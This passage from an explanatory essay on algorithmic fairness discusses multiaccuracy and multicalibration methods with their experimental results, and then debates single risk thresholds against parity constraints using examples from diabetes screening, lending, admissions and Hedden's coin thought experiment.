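The main experiment follows Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. Accuracy in that study differed by up to 34 percentage points between light-skinned men and dark-skinned women. Kim and colleagues trained their own classifier on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and it was right on 98.4% of similar photographs. They then audited it with 855 faces from Buolamwini and Gebru's more balanced collection and tested the result on 415 others.

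The auditor was ridge regression, a simple form of linear regression. Its only information about anyone's race or sex came from a compressed numerical description of each image. For comparison, Kim and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the original network on the same 855 faces, which requires access to the network. The table gives error rates, including those for two groups that appear only in the longer version of the paper.

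| | Original model | MultiaccuracyBoost | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| All women | 21.6% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| All men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

MultiaccuracyBoost stopped after five rounds. Mistakes on dark-skinned women fell sharply, from 35 to 11 among 88 people. Mistakes on men rose from one to four among 230, too few to show much on their own. Retraining did at least as well for every group, so an owner who has this much data and can retrain the network has little reason to prefer MultiaccuracyBoost. With smaller audit sets, MultiaccuracyBoost did better than retraining.

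A second test in the longer version gives firmer evidence about men. Kim and colleagues used a set of faces that was 79% male, with a racial mix similar to that of the original training data. Women's error rate fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, and Black women's fell from 20.4% to 8.2%, compared with 11.6% after retraining. Men's error rate rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. Across the 6,880 test images, that is about 170 fewer mistakes about women and about 135 more about men. Retraining again raised men's error rate less, to 1.9%, and helped women as a whole about equally.

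The paper says the correction lowered the overall error rate from 5.4% to 4.1%, but its figures for men and women average to about 4.9%. Most of the benefit to women therefore came with new mistakes about men. Men's error rate more than quadrupled, which the theorem would allow only because of its 4β term. It was still much lower than women's, and a reader who gives priority to the worst-served group may find the trade-off worthwhile.

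The auditor can also help people see where a model goes wrong. In the first round on the balanced collection, the three images with the largest detected errors were all of women, both Black and white. The images with the smallest detected errors were of men in suits, which suggests that the classifier had learned to treat a suit as a sign of a man. In the second round, the images with the largest detected errors were all of dark-skinned women.

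The errors an auditor can find depend on how the data describe people. When Kim and colleagues replaced the general-purpose description of the images with the original classifier's internal one, the error rate for dark-skinned women fell only to 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on the layer. A network trained mostly on light-skinned faces may discard information about skin colour that an auditor needs.

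### Tests on incomes and a simulated disease

For the second task, Kim and colleagues predicted which of 45,222 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. They removed race and sex from the data, trained a small neural network on 27,145 people, and audited it on 3,017 others, using decision trees with at most five levels. Among the 15,060 people in the test set, the overall error rate fell from 19.3% to 14.7%, and no reported group's error rate rose. Women's error rate fell from 9.3% to 7.2% and men's from 24.2% to 18.3%.

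The error rate fell most for white men, from 24.9% to 18.3%, and least for Black women, from 4.8% to 4.5%. The original model had made mistakes most often about white men. Multiaccuracy corrects errors wherever the auditor can find them, whether or not the people affected belong to a disadvantaged group.

The third task used health data on 40,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large medical research database, but the disease was artificial. Kim and colleagues generated it with a different formula for each of four groups, defined by age and sex, so that a pattern learned from one group would produce wrong predictions for another. They withheld age and sex from both the model and the auditor. After the audit, the error rate for older women, the smallest group in the data, fell from 36.8% to 26.5%. The rate for younger men fell from 12.8% to 11.6%, and the overall rate from 18.9% to 16.0%.

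In both tasks, Kim and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group on the audit data. These models were less accurate overall than MultiaccuracyBoost, and had an error rate of 37.6% for older women in the disease test. The comparison favours MultiaccuracyBoost because it keeps what the original model learned from far more data, whereas a separate model for a small group is trained from scratch on data from only a few hundred people.

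The results show that an auditor can find and reduce errors without knowing who belongs to which group. It is less clear how much a well-built model would gain. Kim and colleagues concede that poor training of the original models may explain some of the improvement, though they doubt it explains all of it.

### Correcting errors or equalising them

Kim and colleagues present parity constraints as limits on how useful a model can be. They were referring especially to work by Michael Kearns and colleagues, who independently proposed in 2017 to extend constraints such as equal false positive rates to large families of overlapping groups. Kearns and colleagues also use an auditor, but their auditor restricts which model the designer may choose during training. The auditor in MultiaccuracyBoost adds corrections to an existing model, and each correction lowers the model's overall cross-entropy.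 In the income test, every group's error rate fell, while equalised odds in the lending example denied loans to 130 more people in A who would have repaid. But the face tests show that a correction can also make decisions worse for one group.

Hardt and colleagues objected that a lender can satisfy demographic parity and still choose borrowers carelessly within a group. Kim and colleagues raise a similar objection to other parity constraints, including equalised odds. Multiaccuracy makes such treatment harder to hide because C includes smaller groups within the protected one. The definition also does not assume that the model's builder acted in good faith.

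Hébert-Johnson and colleagues go further and argue that equal error rates can be the wrong aim even for a perfect forecaster. They imagine one who, a year ahead, gives each of ten winter days a 0.8 chance of rain in city A and a 0.2 chance in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts could hardly have been better. The mayor of A still complains that the forecaster was far more pessimistic about A's sunny days than B's, though they were just as sunny. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reply that nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance, so the difference is no sign of discrimination.

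Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the example of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. They want a company that predicts genetic risk to predict accurately within both populations, even if false positives remain more common among Ashkenazi customers. The company should not lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalise false positive rates, or give all of them the same estimate because of their ancestry.

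Both examples are persuasive against the idea that unequal error rates prove bias, which Hardt and colleagues also reject, but less persuasive against their argument about incentives. A forecaster cannot make next year's weather easier to predict, but a lender may be able to learn more about its applicants. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that preferential treatment may be right when past discrimination has lowered a group's income. They describe equalised odds as a tool for such treatment, and offer their own standard for cases where the recorded outcomes are sound and the danger is in how an algorithm learns from them.

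### Multicalibration

A model can be right on average for a group and still make serious errors within it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which everyone has a 0.5 chance of the outcome, but the model gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The average score is correct, but people with the same chance of the outcome receive different scores. If no test in C can tell the two halves apart, the model is still multiaccurate.

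They therefore proposed a stronger property, multicalibration, which requires the scores to be calibrated within every group in C. The model above doesn't meet this requirement, because only half of the people with a score of 1 have the outcome. The algorithm for multicalibration resembles the one for multiaccuracy, but it sorts scores into narrow bands and corrects each combination of group and band separately.

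Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this need not make a model less accurate. For any collection of models, there is a multicalibrated model whose squared error is at most 6α higher than that of the best model in the collection. If making a model multicalibrated changes its scores a lot, it also makes them more accurate.

The drawback is the amount of data and computing required. Each correction moves people from one band to another, so the combinations the algorithm must check depend on what it has already found in the data. Reusing the same sample then risks fitting noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control this risk with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one person's record can influence the result. Even so, the number of examples in their bound grows as 1/α^5.5, compared with 1/α² for multiaccuracy. Halving the tolerance α multiplies their bound by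 about 45 and the multiaccuracy bound by 4.

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, looked for something in between. They note that full multicalibration becomes impractical when a model must choose among more than a few outcomes, because the data it needs grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. They define a ladder of conditions with multiaccuracy on the lowest rung. The second rung adds, for every test c, the requirement that

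E[c(x) f(x)(y − f(x))] ≈ 0.

In effect, this multiplies each error by the person's score, so errors at high scores count more. In the example where the group is split between scores of 1 and 0, the average of y − f is zero, but the average of f(y − f) is ½ × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25, so the model fails.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that a model on the second rung cannot be overconfident in any group that C covers. The average of its squared scores in the group cannot exceed the average of the squared true chances by more than a small tolerance. In the example the averages are 0.5 and 0.25, which breaks this limit. For any fixed rung, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes.

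### Calibrated multiaccuracy

Another compromise combines multiaccuracy in every group with ordinary calibration over the whole population. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the calibration adds.

Their first result shows that multiaccuracy alone can guarantee little. They construct a case in which one simple yes-or-no rule in C predicts the outcome correctly 75% of the time, and the scores are perfectly multiaccurate for C. Yet no way of turning the scores into decisions does better than a coin toss. Multiaccuracy guarantees useful scores only when some rule in C is right more than 75% of the time. If the best rule is right 90% of the time, it guarantees about 80% accuracy.

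This weakness disappears when the scores are also calibrated overall. Giving the positive decision to everyone with a score above 0.5 is then at least as accurate as the best rule in C, apart from a small tolerance. Calibration alone would allow a model to give everyone the base rate, but multiaccuracy rules this out if C contains a useful rule, because the scores must reflect that rule. Calibration ensures that scores far from 0.5 indicate likely or unlikely outcomes.

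Calibrated multiaccuracy, which adds overall calibration to multiaccuracy, takes about as much computation as multiaccuracy alone. Casacuberta and colleagues count how often an algorithm must call the auditor. If β is the strength of the patterns that the auditor reliably finds and τ is the tolerance, multiaccuracy needs on the order of 1/β² calls with or without overall calibration, while multicalibration needs on the order of 1/(τ²β⁴). If β and τ are both 0.1, multiaccuracy needs 100 calls and multicalibration needs a million, before constant factors. Practitioners can also achieve calibrated multiaccuracy with standard regression and calibration software.

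These gains are in accuracy across the whole population, and a protected group can still receive meaningless scores. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of older and younger applicants, and assigns a score of 0.6 to half of each group and 0.4 to the other half. Among older applicants, 70% of those who score 0.6 repay, compared with 30% of those who score 0.4. Among younger applicants, 50% repay at either score.

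| Share who repay | Score 0.6 | Score 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older applicants | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Younger applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both groups | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The scores are right on average in each age group and calibrated overall, so they satisfy calibrated multiaccuracy for tests of age. But they contain no information about younger applicants, and a threshold of 0.5 refuses half of them for no reason. Multicalibration would expose this fault because it checks each score within each group.

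### Correcting errors in one step

MultiaccuracyBoost may need many rounds, each with a newly trained auditor. Long, Alghamdi and colleagues, in *Kernel Multiaccuracy*, replace them with a single correction. Their tests come from a very flexible class of functions based on a kernel, a formula k(x, x′) that measures how similar two people's data are. For this class, no search is necessary, because a formula gives the test that detects the largest error:

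c*(x) ∝ E[(Y − f(X)) k(x, X)].

To score a new person, the method averages the model's past errors, giving more weight to people who resemble the new one. Suppose three past applicants had outcomes that differed from their scores by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.5, and their similarities to a new applicant are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The weighted average is (0.54 + 0.32 − 0.05)/3 = 0.27. The method multiplies this by a constant chosen on separate data and adds the result to the score. If the constant is 0.5, a score of 0.40 rises to about 0.54.

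Long and colleagues tested the method on eight prediction tasks from US census data, covering income, health insurance, employment and moving house. In most experiments it brought the multiaccuracy error on new data below their target of 0.01, and the models ranked people by risk about as well as before or better. A standard calibration step afterwards also improved the scores' overall calibration. The combination matched or outperformed MCBoost on both multiaccuracy error and calibration error. MCBoost makes repeated corrections like those of MultiaccuracyBoost.

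Part of this advantage comes from how multiaccuracy was measured. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own kernel tests, while the rival methods aimed to pass different ones. One step is provably enough only for the simplest, linear kernel, and the method does not guarantee multicalibration. Their measures also average over everyone, so they do not show whether any particular protected group gained. Long and colleagues leave open how the groups that the kernel detects relate to familiar ones such as race and sex.

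## The case for one risk threshold and no parity constraint

A lender with accurate scores could apply one threshold to everyone and accept whatever error rates result. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler, Nilforoshan, Shroff and Goel defend this approach in the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They judge a decision rule by its consequences for people and argue that parity constraints often make those consequences worse, even for the protected group.

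### Where the threshold comes from

Their main example is screening for diabetes. A blood test costs the patient money, takes time and causes some discomfort. Let c be this total burden, and let b be the benefit of early treatment to a patient with the disease, measured in the same units. The formula for the lender's threshold, l/(g + l), applies here too. Testing a patient without diabetes loses c and testing a patient with it gains b − c, so l = c and g = b − c. A test is therefore worthwhile when the patient's risk is above c/b. If the benefit of treatment is 50 times the burden of the test, doctors should test everyone with a risk above 2%.

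The patient's group does not appear in the formula. A patient with a 3% risk gains the same from a test whatever their race. Doctors can test as many people as they like, so testing one patient does not stop them from testing another. The rule that is best for each patient is therefore best for every group. Under any other rule, doctors would test some people who would be better off without a test, or fail to test some who would be better off with one.

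### What equal screening would cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from age, race and body mass index, with data from a national health survey of about 15,000 Americans aged 18 to 70. They used a threshold of 1.5%, which earlier researchers had drawn from national screening advice. That threshold implies that treatment is worth about 67 times what a test costs.

| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
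|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 11% | 9% |
| Tested, with one threshold of 1.5% | 81% | 69% |
| False positive rate at that threshold | 79% | 67% |
| Threshold at which doctors test 75% of the group | 2.2% | 1% |

The single threshold violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. To test 75% of each group, doctors would have to use a threshold of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. They would then turn away an Asian patient with a risk of 2%, for whom a test is worth a third more than it costs, and test a White patient with a risk of 1.2%, for whom it is worth a fifth less than it costs. Both patients would be worse off than under the single threshold, with no benefit to any other patient.

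Equal opportunity causes similar harm. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) analysed 18,000 people from the same survey with a slightly different model. With a single threshold of 1.5%, doctors would miss 1.7% of White people with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian people with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for White people and 2.5% for Asian people would make both figures 0.7%. Doctors would find more of the White patients who have diabetes, but only by testing many other White people whose risk is too low to justify a test. They would miss at least seven times as many of the Asian patients who have diabetes.

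These harms are real but small. In the first analysis, equal screening changes the decision for only about 6% of each group, all of them close to the threshold. Nobody loses more than about half the cost of a test, and the average loss across either group is less than 3% of that cost. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) examines a related choice and also finds small stakes. Estimating risk with race and ethnicity, rather than without them, is worth about $1.50 a person if a test costs $100. The diabetes case is therefore better evidence that equal screening has no medical benefit than that it does serious damage.

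### Why error rates differ under one threshold

Every patient faced the same threshold, although the gap in false positive rates looks like unequal treatment. A false positive rate is an average over everyone without the disease, including people whose risk is nowhere near the threshold. Suppose doctors test 670 of 1,000 White adults who do not have diabetes. Now add 200 slim 20-year-olds with almost no risk. Doctors will not test them, so the false positive rate falls from 67% to 56%, although nobody's treatment has changed.

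Economists and statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. The margin is the threshold, where a small difference in risk changes the decision. Error rates depend largely on people away from the margin, so they reveal the shape of a group's risk distribution more than the standard a doctor or lender applies. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) credits the legal scholar Ian Ayres with the warning that average outcomes can mislead in this way. It proposes to compare people exactly at the threshold t:

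Pr(Y = 1 | S = t, A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = t, B).

A model that ignores race can fail this test. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues left race out of their diabetes model, White patients with a score of 1.5% had a true risk of about 1%, and Asian patients with the same score had one of about 3%. Doctors using the model would think they were applying one threshold but would be applying two. COMPAS ignores sex and has a similar fault. Among people with a score of 7, about 55% of women and 65% of men reoffended, so a judge who treats them alike holds women to a harsher standard.

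Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore object both to parity constraints and to leaving race and sex out of risk scores. They accept that there can be good reasons to leave race and sex out, since race-specific medical scores might encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races, and sex-specific crime scores might reduce trust in the courts.

*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a rule departs from a single threshold by comparing a model's decisions with those that one threshold on people's true chances would produce. In the lending example, the original decisions match the single-threshold decisions exactly. Equalised odds changes about 227 of the 2,000 decisions, refusing 162 people in A who are likely to repay and lending to 65 people in B who are unlikely to repay.

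### What Theorem 9 proves

The diabetes case is an instance of Theorem 9 in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Suppose risk varies continuously within each group and the best threshold is between 0 and 1. Then, for almost every combination of risk distributions, no rule that maximises total benefit satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates.

"Almost every" here means that a random choice of distributions would have no chance of producing an exception. Exceptions do exist, such as two groups with identical distributions. They are rare because parity requires the areas under two different curves to match exactly, and a tiny change in either curve breaks the match.

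The theorem also rules out equalised odds, because it requires equal false positive rates. The theorem extends to equal opportunity if "no diabetes" is treated as the outcome and "no test" as the positive decision. The false positive rate is then the share of people with diabetes whom doctors don't test, which equal opportunity requires to be the same across groups.

But the theorem does not establish how large the gap is. A difference of a hundredth of a percentage point violates exact parity, and a regulator who allowed a difference of two points might find that the best rule already complies. The American Diabetes Association recommends screening from the age of 35, or earlier for people who are overweight and have other risk factors. *Clinical performance and health equity implications* assesses this advice using data on 5,287 adults. The criteria picked out 95% of people with diabetes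 or raised blood sugar and excluded only 27% of the rest, with no overall difference by race or ethnicity, though there were differences among men. The criteria do not apply a threshold to estimated risk, so they are not a counterexample to the theorem, but they show that gaps in error rates can be small in practice.

Theorem 9 also does not identify who loses from a constraint. It defines the best rule as the one with the greatest total benefit, so it cannot persuade someone who values equality for its own sake.

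### Limited places: college admissions

A college with limited places cannot do what is best for every applicant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an admissions committee whose members all want a better-prepared class and more students from a disadvantaged group, but disagree about how to trade one against the other. In the researchers' simulation, a million applicants compete for 250,000 places. Members of the disadvantaged group have had fewer educational opportunities and so have lower test scores on average. The measure of preparation is an applicant's estimated chance of graduating if admitted.

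The simulation tested five definitions of fairness. One of them, counterfactual equalised odds, adapts equalised odds to decisions that affect the outcome. Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college must admit the same share of each group, and it must do the same among those who would not. Under all five definitions, the college could have chosen another policy with both a better-prepared class and more students from the disadvantaged group.

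An efficient policy ranks applicants by preparation within each of the two groups and sets a cut-off for each group. Because the number of places is fixed, choosing one cut-off determines the other. If the college chooses them to equalise admission rates for future graduates, equal rates for everyone else would be a coincidence. To meet both conditions, the college must stop admitting strictly by preparation within a group, just as the lender had to draw lots.

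Suppose a college rejects a disadvantaged applicant with a 0.7 chance of graduating and admits another from the same group with a 0.5 chance. Swapping them adds 0.2 to the expected number of graduates and leaves diversity unchanged. The college can then replace an admitted student from the other group with another disadvantaged applicant whose chance of graduating is 0.1 lower than that student's. The class now has one more disadvantaged student, and the expected number of graduates is still 0.1 higher than before.

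Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant's chance of admission would, on average, be the same if their race were different. This can force a college to admit by lottery. Suppose the applicant with the highest chance of admission could have had any test score if their race were different. The average chance across those scores must equal the highest chance, which is possible only if every score carries that chance. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so all applicants must have the same chance of admission.

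Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues had already proved the main result for definitions of fairness that depend on cause and effect, in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). The 2023 paper adds a version for ordinary equalised odds. The result does not apply to demographic parity or equal opportunity, because each adds only one condition, which the college's one free choice can sometimes satisfy.

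The admissions result counts against equalised odds but doesn't support a single threshold, because the better policies use a different cut-off for each race. In 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. The proof shows only that a better policy exists, and a college that gave up equalised odds might instead choose a policy that admitted fewer disadvantaged students.

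### A constraint that helps one subgroup and hurts another

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also studied a programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs. They used artificial records closely modelled on those of about 43,000 White and 5,600 Black patients, and assumed the programme had room for 2% of patients. The model predicted who would have high medical costs, an outcome with problems of its own.

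Without a constraint, the programme enrolled 758 patients who went on to have high costs, and 205 of those enrolled were Black. Equal opportunity reduced these numbers to 747 and 113. Black patients had high costs more often, so the unconstrained model found a larger share of the high-cost patients among them than among other patients. To equalise the shares, the programme had to set a higher risk threshold for Black patients.

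Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had lower costs than White patients, and the same constraint increased the number of Black patients enrolled. So the constraint can help or harm a protected group, depending on how risk is distributed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would rather choose openly among the efficient policies, some of which enrol even more Black patients.

### The lending example from the borrowers' side

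The lender's threshold of 0.5 reflects only what the lender gains and loses. Whether equalised odds helps group B depends on how loans affect borrowers. A repaid loan might pay for a car that gets someone to work, while a default might ruin the borrower's credit record.

Suppose a repaid loan helps a borrower k times as much as a default hurts one. Under equalised odds, B has 13 more repaid loans and 52 more defaults, so its welfare changes by 13k − 52. A has 130 fewer repaid loans and 32 fewer defaults, so its welfare changes by 32 − 130k. The table gives both changes in units of the harm from one default.

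| Benefit of a repaid loan, relative to the harm of a default (k) | Change for B | Change for A |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | −49 | +6 |
| Equal | −39 | −97 |
| Twice | −26 | −227 |
| Five times | +13 | −616 |

B gains only if k is greater than 4, and A only if k is less than a quarter. Both groups lose if k is between those values.

Even when B gains, a lower threshold would help it more. If k is above 4, a loan is worth having on average for someone with a 0.2 chance of repaying. Borrowers would then do better if the lender accepted everybody, which would give B 800 more loans instead of 65. This would also satisfy equalised odds, since both groups would have true and false positive rates of 100%.

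The lender would lose money on those loans and would not choose to make them. A defender of equalised odds could reply that a regulator may be able to require equal error rates but not unprofitable lending on that scale. Even so, when k is 5, A loses about 47 times what B gains from the constraint. The ratio would differ with finer scores, but the example shows that we can't infer from a smaller gap in error rates whether a group's members are better off.

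Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, use a measure that is more favourable to parity constraints. They define a group's welfare as the share of its members who get the positive decision, so a loan counts as a benefit even if the borrower defaults. By this measure, equalised odds helps B and harms A in the lending example.

Hu and Chen prove that tightening a fairness constraint can leave both groups with fewer positive decisions. They study support vector machines, classifiers that draw a flat boundary between the people they accept and those they refuse. The constraint limits how strongly a person's position relative to the boundary can depend on their group. Tightening the limit moves the boundary. A small shift may change nobody's decision and only make the classifier fit the data less well. When the boundary crosses someone, that person may lose a positive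 decision rather than gain one.

In tests on a standard dataset of American incomes, the shares of women and men who got the positive decision rose and fell as the constraint tightened. At some points both groups did worse than under a looser constraint. Someone who always prefers the stricter version therefore violates the Pareto principle of choosing an option that everyone affected prefers. But the theorem compares stricter constraints with looser ones, and doesn't establish that either group usually ends up worse off than with no constraint. The experiments also used a convenient approximation that doesn't directly require equal error rates.

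### Where the argument for one threshold is weak

A single threshold treats people alike only if their scores are accurate. The diabetes model puts all Asian Americans in one category. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* covers about 90,000 Chinese, Filipino and South Asian members of a Californian health plan and reports that diabetes was more common among the Filipino and South Asian members than among the Chinese members. One estimate for all three groups would tend to understate the risk for Filipino and South Asian members, so some of them would miss a test they should have.

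Multiaccuracy is designed to find errors like this, if the data let an auditor distinguish the groups. The two approaches are therefore compatible, because an auditor can correct the scores before one threshold is used to make decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend checking calibration in each group and mention multicalibration as a way to improve it, but they warn that calibrated scores can still discriminate.

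Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives is harder to answer. The case for one threshold takes the lender's information as given, but half of B's repayers score 0.2 only because the lender knows too little about them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would weigh the cost of better data against its benefits to every group, and they note that a few facts usually provide most of the predictive power. A lender that considers only its own profit will not count the benefits to borrowers. Without a parity constraint, someone else has to either make the lender collect the data or pay for it.

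The argument also assumes that people agree about costs and benefits. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) notes that Hu and Chen add up welfare within each group, while the 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* assigns fixed benefits and costs to each group's outcomes. Such sums give no extra weight to people who are already badly off. Hu and Chen show that any set of decisions is optimal under some weighting of people's welfare, so choosing a rule always involves judging whose welfare matters most.

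That judgement becomes unavoidable when money is short. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that pays for rides to court so that defendants are not jailed for missing hearings. Black defendants live farther from the court on average, so their rides cost more. If the city wants as many people as possible to appear, it will spend more of the money on White defendants, but fewer people will appear if it gives rides to equal shares of both groups. The city cannot use risk estimates to decide which it should prefer, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest surveying the public about such choices.

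One threshold can also be wrong when the same decision does more harm in some cases than in others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of detaining a single parent before trial, which may do more harm than detaining someone without children and so may justify a different threshold.

Finally, the diabetes argument assumes that a decision about one person does not affect others. In the 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this assumption is often false. Different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a diverse student body might benefit every student. They still reject parity constraints in these cases, because equal error rates need not produce either result.

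### When the risk itself comes from injustice

The deepest objection is that equal treatment of equal risks is not neutral if injustice made the risks unequal. Suppose people in B repay less often because banks refused loans to their parents, who therefore had no savings to pass on. A lender with perfectly accurate scores would also refuse many of the children. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. Some legal scholars similarly argue that discrimination law should prevent the subordination of disadvantaged groups as well as classification by race or sex.

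On this view, an accurate score explains why the lender refuses more people in B but does not justify it. Defenders of parity can add that the lender chose a rule that burdens B, and that equal error rates would make the lender share that burden.

This is a good reason to depart from a single threshold, but a weaker reason to equalise error rates. The size of an error-rate gap depends on how risk is spread within each group, so it does not measure how much injustice the group has suffered. Suppose Asian Americans' higher diabetes risk were partly due to past neglect, and policymakers decided to count the benefit of treating them at one and a half times its usual value. The threshold for Asian Americans would fall from 1.5% to 1%, and doctors would test more of them, whereas demographic parity would raise the threshold to 2.2%.

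In lending, parity gives B more loans, as a remedy for past injustice might. A defender could therefore support it as a rough substitute when nobody will agree to a direct remedy, because a regulator can check error rates without settling how much past injustice contributed to each group's risk. But in the lending example, four out of five of the extra loans would go to people who default. A subsidy or easier repayment terms for B would address the injustice without requiring the lender to refuse people in A who would probably repay.

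## Whether equality is worth having when nobody gains

A gap in error rates may be unfair in itself, even if it is a poor measure of past injustice. A lender might then owe its applicants equal error rates even when equalising them takes loans from some applicants and gives none to anyone else. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that the gap itself is unfair. His paper *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) argues this using biased coins, so that no history of discrimination can influence our judgement.

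### Coins in two rooms

Suppose each person in a population gets a random biased coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads when it is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to do better, and this one doesn't use room assignments.

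Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, lands heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, lands tails | 3 | 4 |
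| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Correct predictions | 80% | 60% |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria that researchers have proposed as conditions of fairness. The method satisfies only calibration within groups and violates the other ten, including demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and the ratio of error rates that Hellman compares. The base rates are equal here, so they cannot explain the violations, although the impossibility results made it seem that unequal base rates were the source of the problem. The gaps again arise from inframarginality, because most people in room A are clear cases and everyone in room B is a close one.

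A single counterexample, however artificial, is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. Hedden admits that this one is artificial, since nobody has been oppressed because of their room and the rooms have no influence on the coins. He also accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness, which is important when the groups are large. With thousands of people in each room, random assignment would give the two rooms almost the same mix of coins, and the gaps would nearly vanish. A large and lasting gap between groups of millions therefore has some cause other than chance, and that cause may well be unjust.

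The argument also concerns predictions more than decisions. One remedy Hedden suggests for unjust results is to set a different risk threshold for each group, which is how a lender would equalise true positive rates. Someone could therefore accept the argument about the coins and still support equal opportunity as a policy, but they would need a reason other than unfairness in the scores.

A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute holds that the coin case does not cover most automated decision systems in use. A coin's label describes that coin, but a lender's score for an applicant is based on what other people with similar records did. An applicant can object to that, especially if the method works worse for people like her. The reply concedes that the ten criteria are not necessary for every system and maintains only that they might be for some. *Post Hoc Interventions and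 Machine Bias* disputes calibration, the criterion that Hedden did not reject. It argues that we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that algorithms should be no different. If so, calibration gives no general reason to leave unequal false positive rates uncorrected.

### Grant counts errors differently

The philosopher David Gray Grant thinks equalised odds can withstand the coin example if we change what counts as an error. The usual version compares a decision with what happens later, such as whether a borrower repays. Grant compares it with what is true of the person at the time. A qualification can be a plain fact, such as having a tumour, or a disposition, such as a borrower's real chance of repaying. A borrower whose real chance is above the lender's threshold is qualified, even if bad luck later leads to a default. In his version, a fair procedure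 must give qualified people the same chance of a positive decision whichever group they belong to, and must do the same for unqualified people.

In the coin case, the method predicts heads for everyone whose coin favours heads and for nobody else. The rates are 100% and 0% in both rooms, so the method satisfies Grant's version.

A lender can still be unfair under his version. In the original lending example, each score was the applicant's real chance of repaying, so the lender accepted every qualified applicant in both groups. Now suppose that, of the 800 people in B with a score of 0.2, 100 have a real chance of 0.9 and 700 have a real chance of 0.1. As before, 160 of them repay, so the scores are still calibrated. But B now has 300 qualified applicants, and the lender accepts only 200 of them, while it accepts all 500 qualified applicants in A.

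Grant expects such mixtures to be common, because social disadvantage produces misleading evidence. Some accepted risk factors for reoffending in effect measure a person's economic opportunities, so a defendant from a poor background can look more dangerous than an equally low-risk defendant from a rich one.

This explains what is wrong with neglecting B better than the usual account does, but nobody can check it from the lender's records, because the scores and repayments are identical in the two cases even though only one is unfair. Grant accepts that we cannot always tell whether a procedure is fair. A regulator would need an independent way to estimate real chances to enforce his requirement.

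*Fair Equality of Chances* offers a more general principle, that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same expectation of advantage, regardless of group. This principle becomes equalised odds if the outcome justifies the treatment and the decision is the advantage, and predictive parity if those roles are reversed. It therefore supports equalised odds for loans only if future repayment is what entitles a person to a loan and the loan is an advantage to whoever gets it. The second condition is doubtful for a borrower whom default would ruin. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, discuss a more demanding ideal, on which everyone must also have had enough opportunity to become qualified, which equal error rates do not measure.

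Suppose Grant is right about the lender with 100 hidden good risks in B. The lender could comply by finding them, or by refusing a random third of A's qualified applicants, so that qualified applicants in both groups had a two-thirds chance of a loan.

### The levelling-down objection

Derek Parfit raised the levelling-down objection against the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, blinding everyone who can see would be better in one respect than leaving some people blind and others sighted, even though it would help nobody. Many philosophers find this implication incredible.

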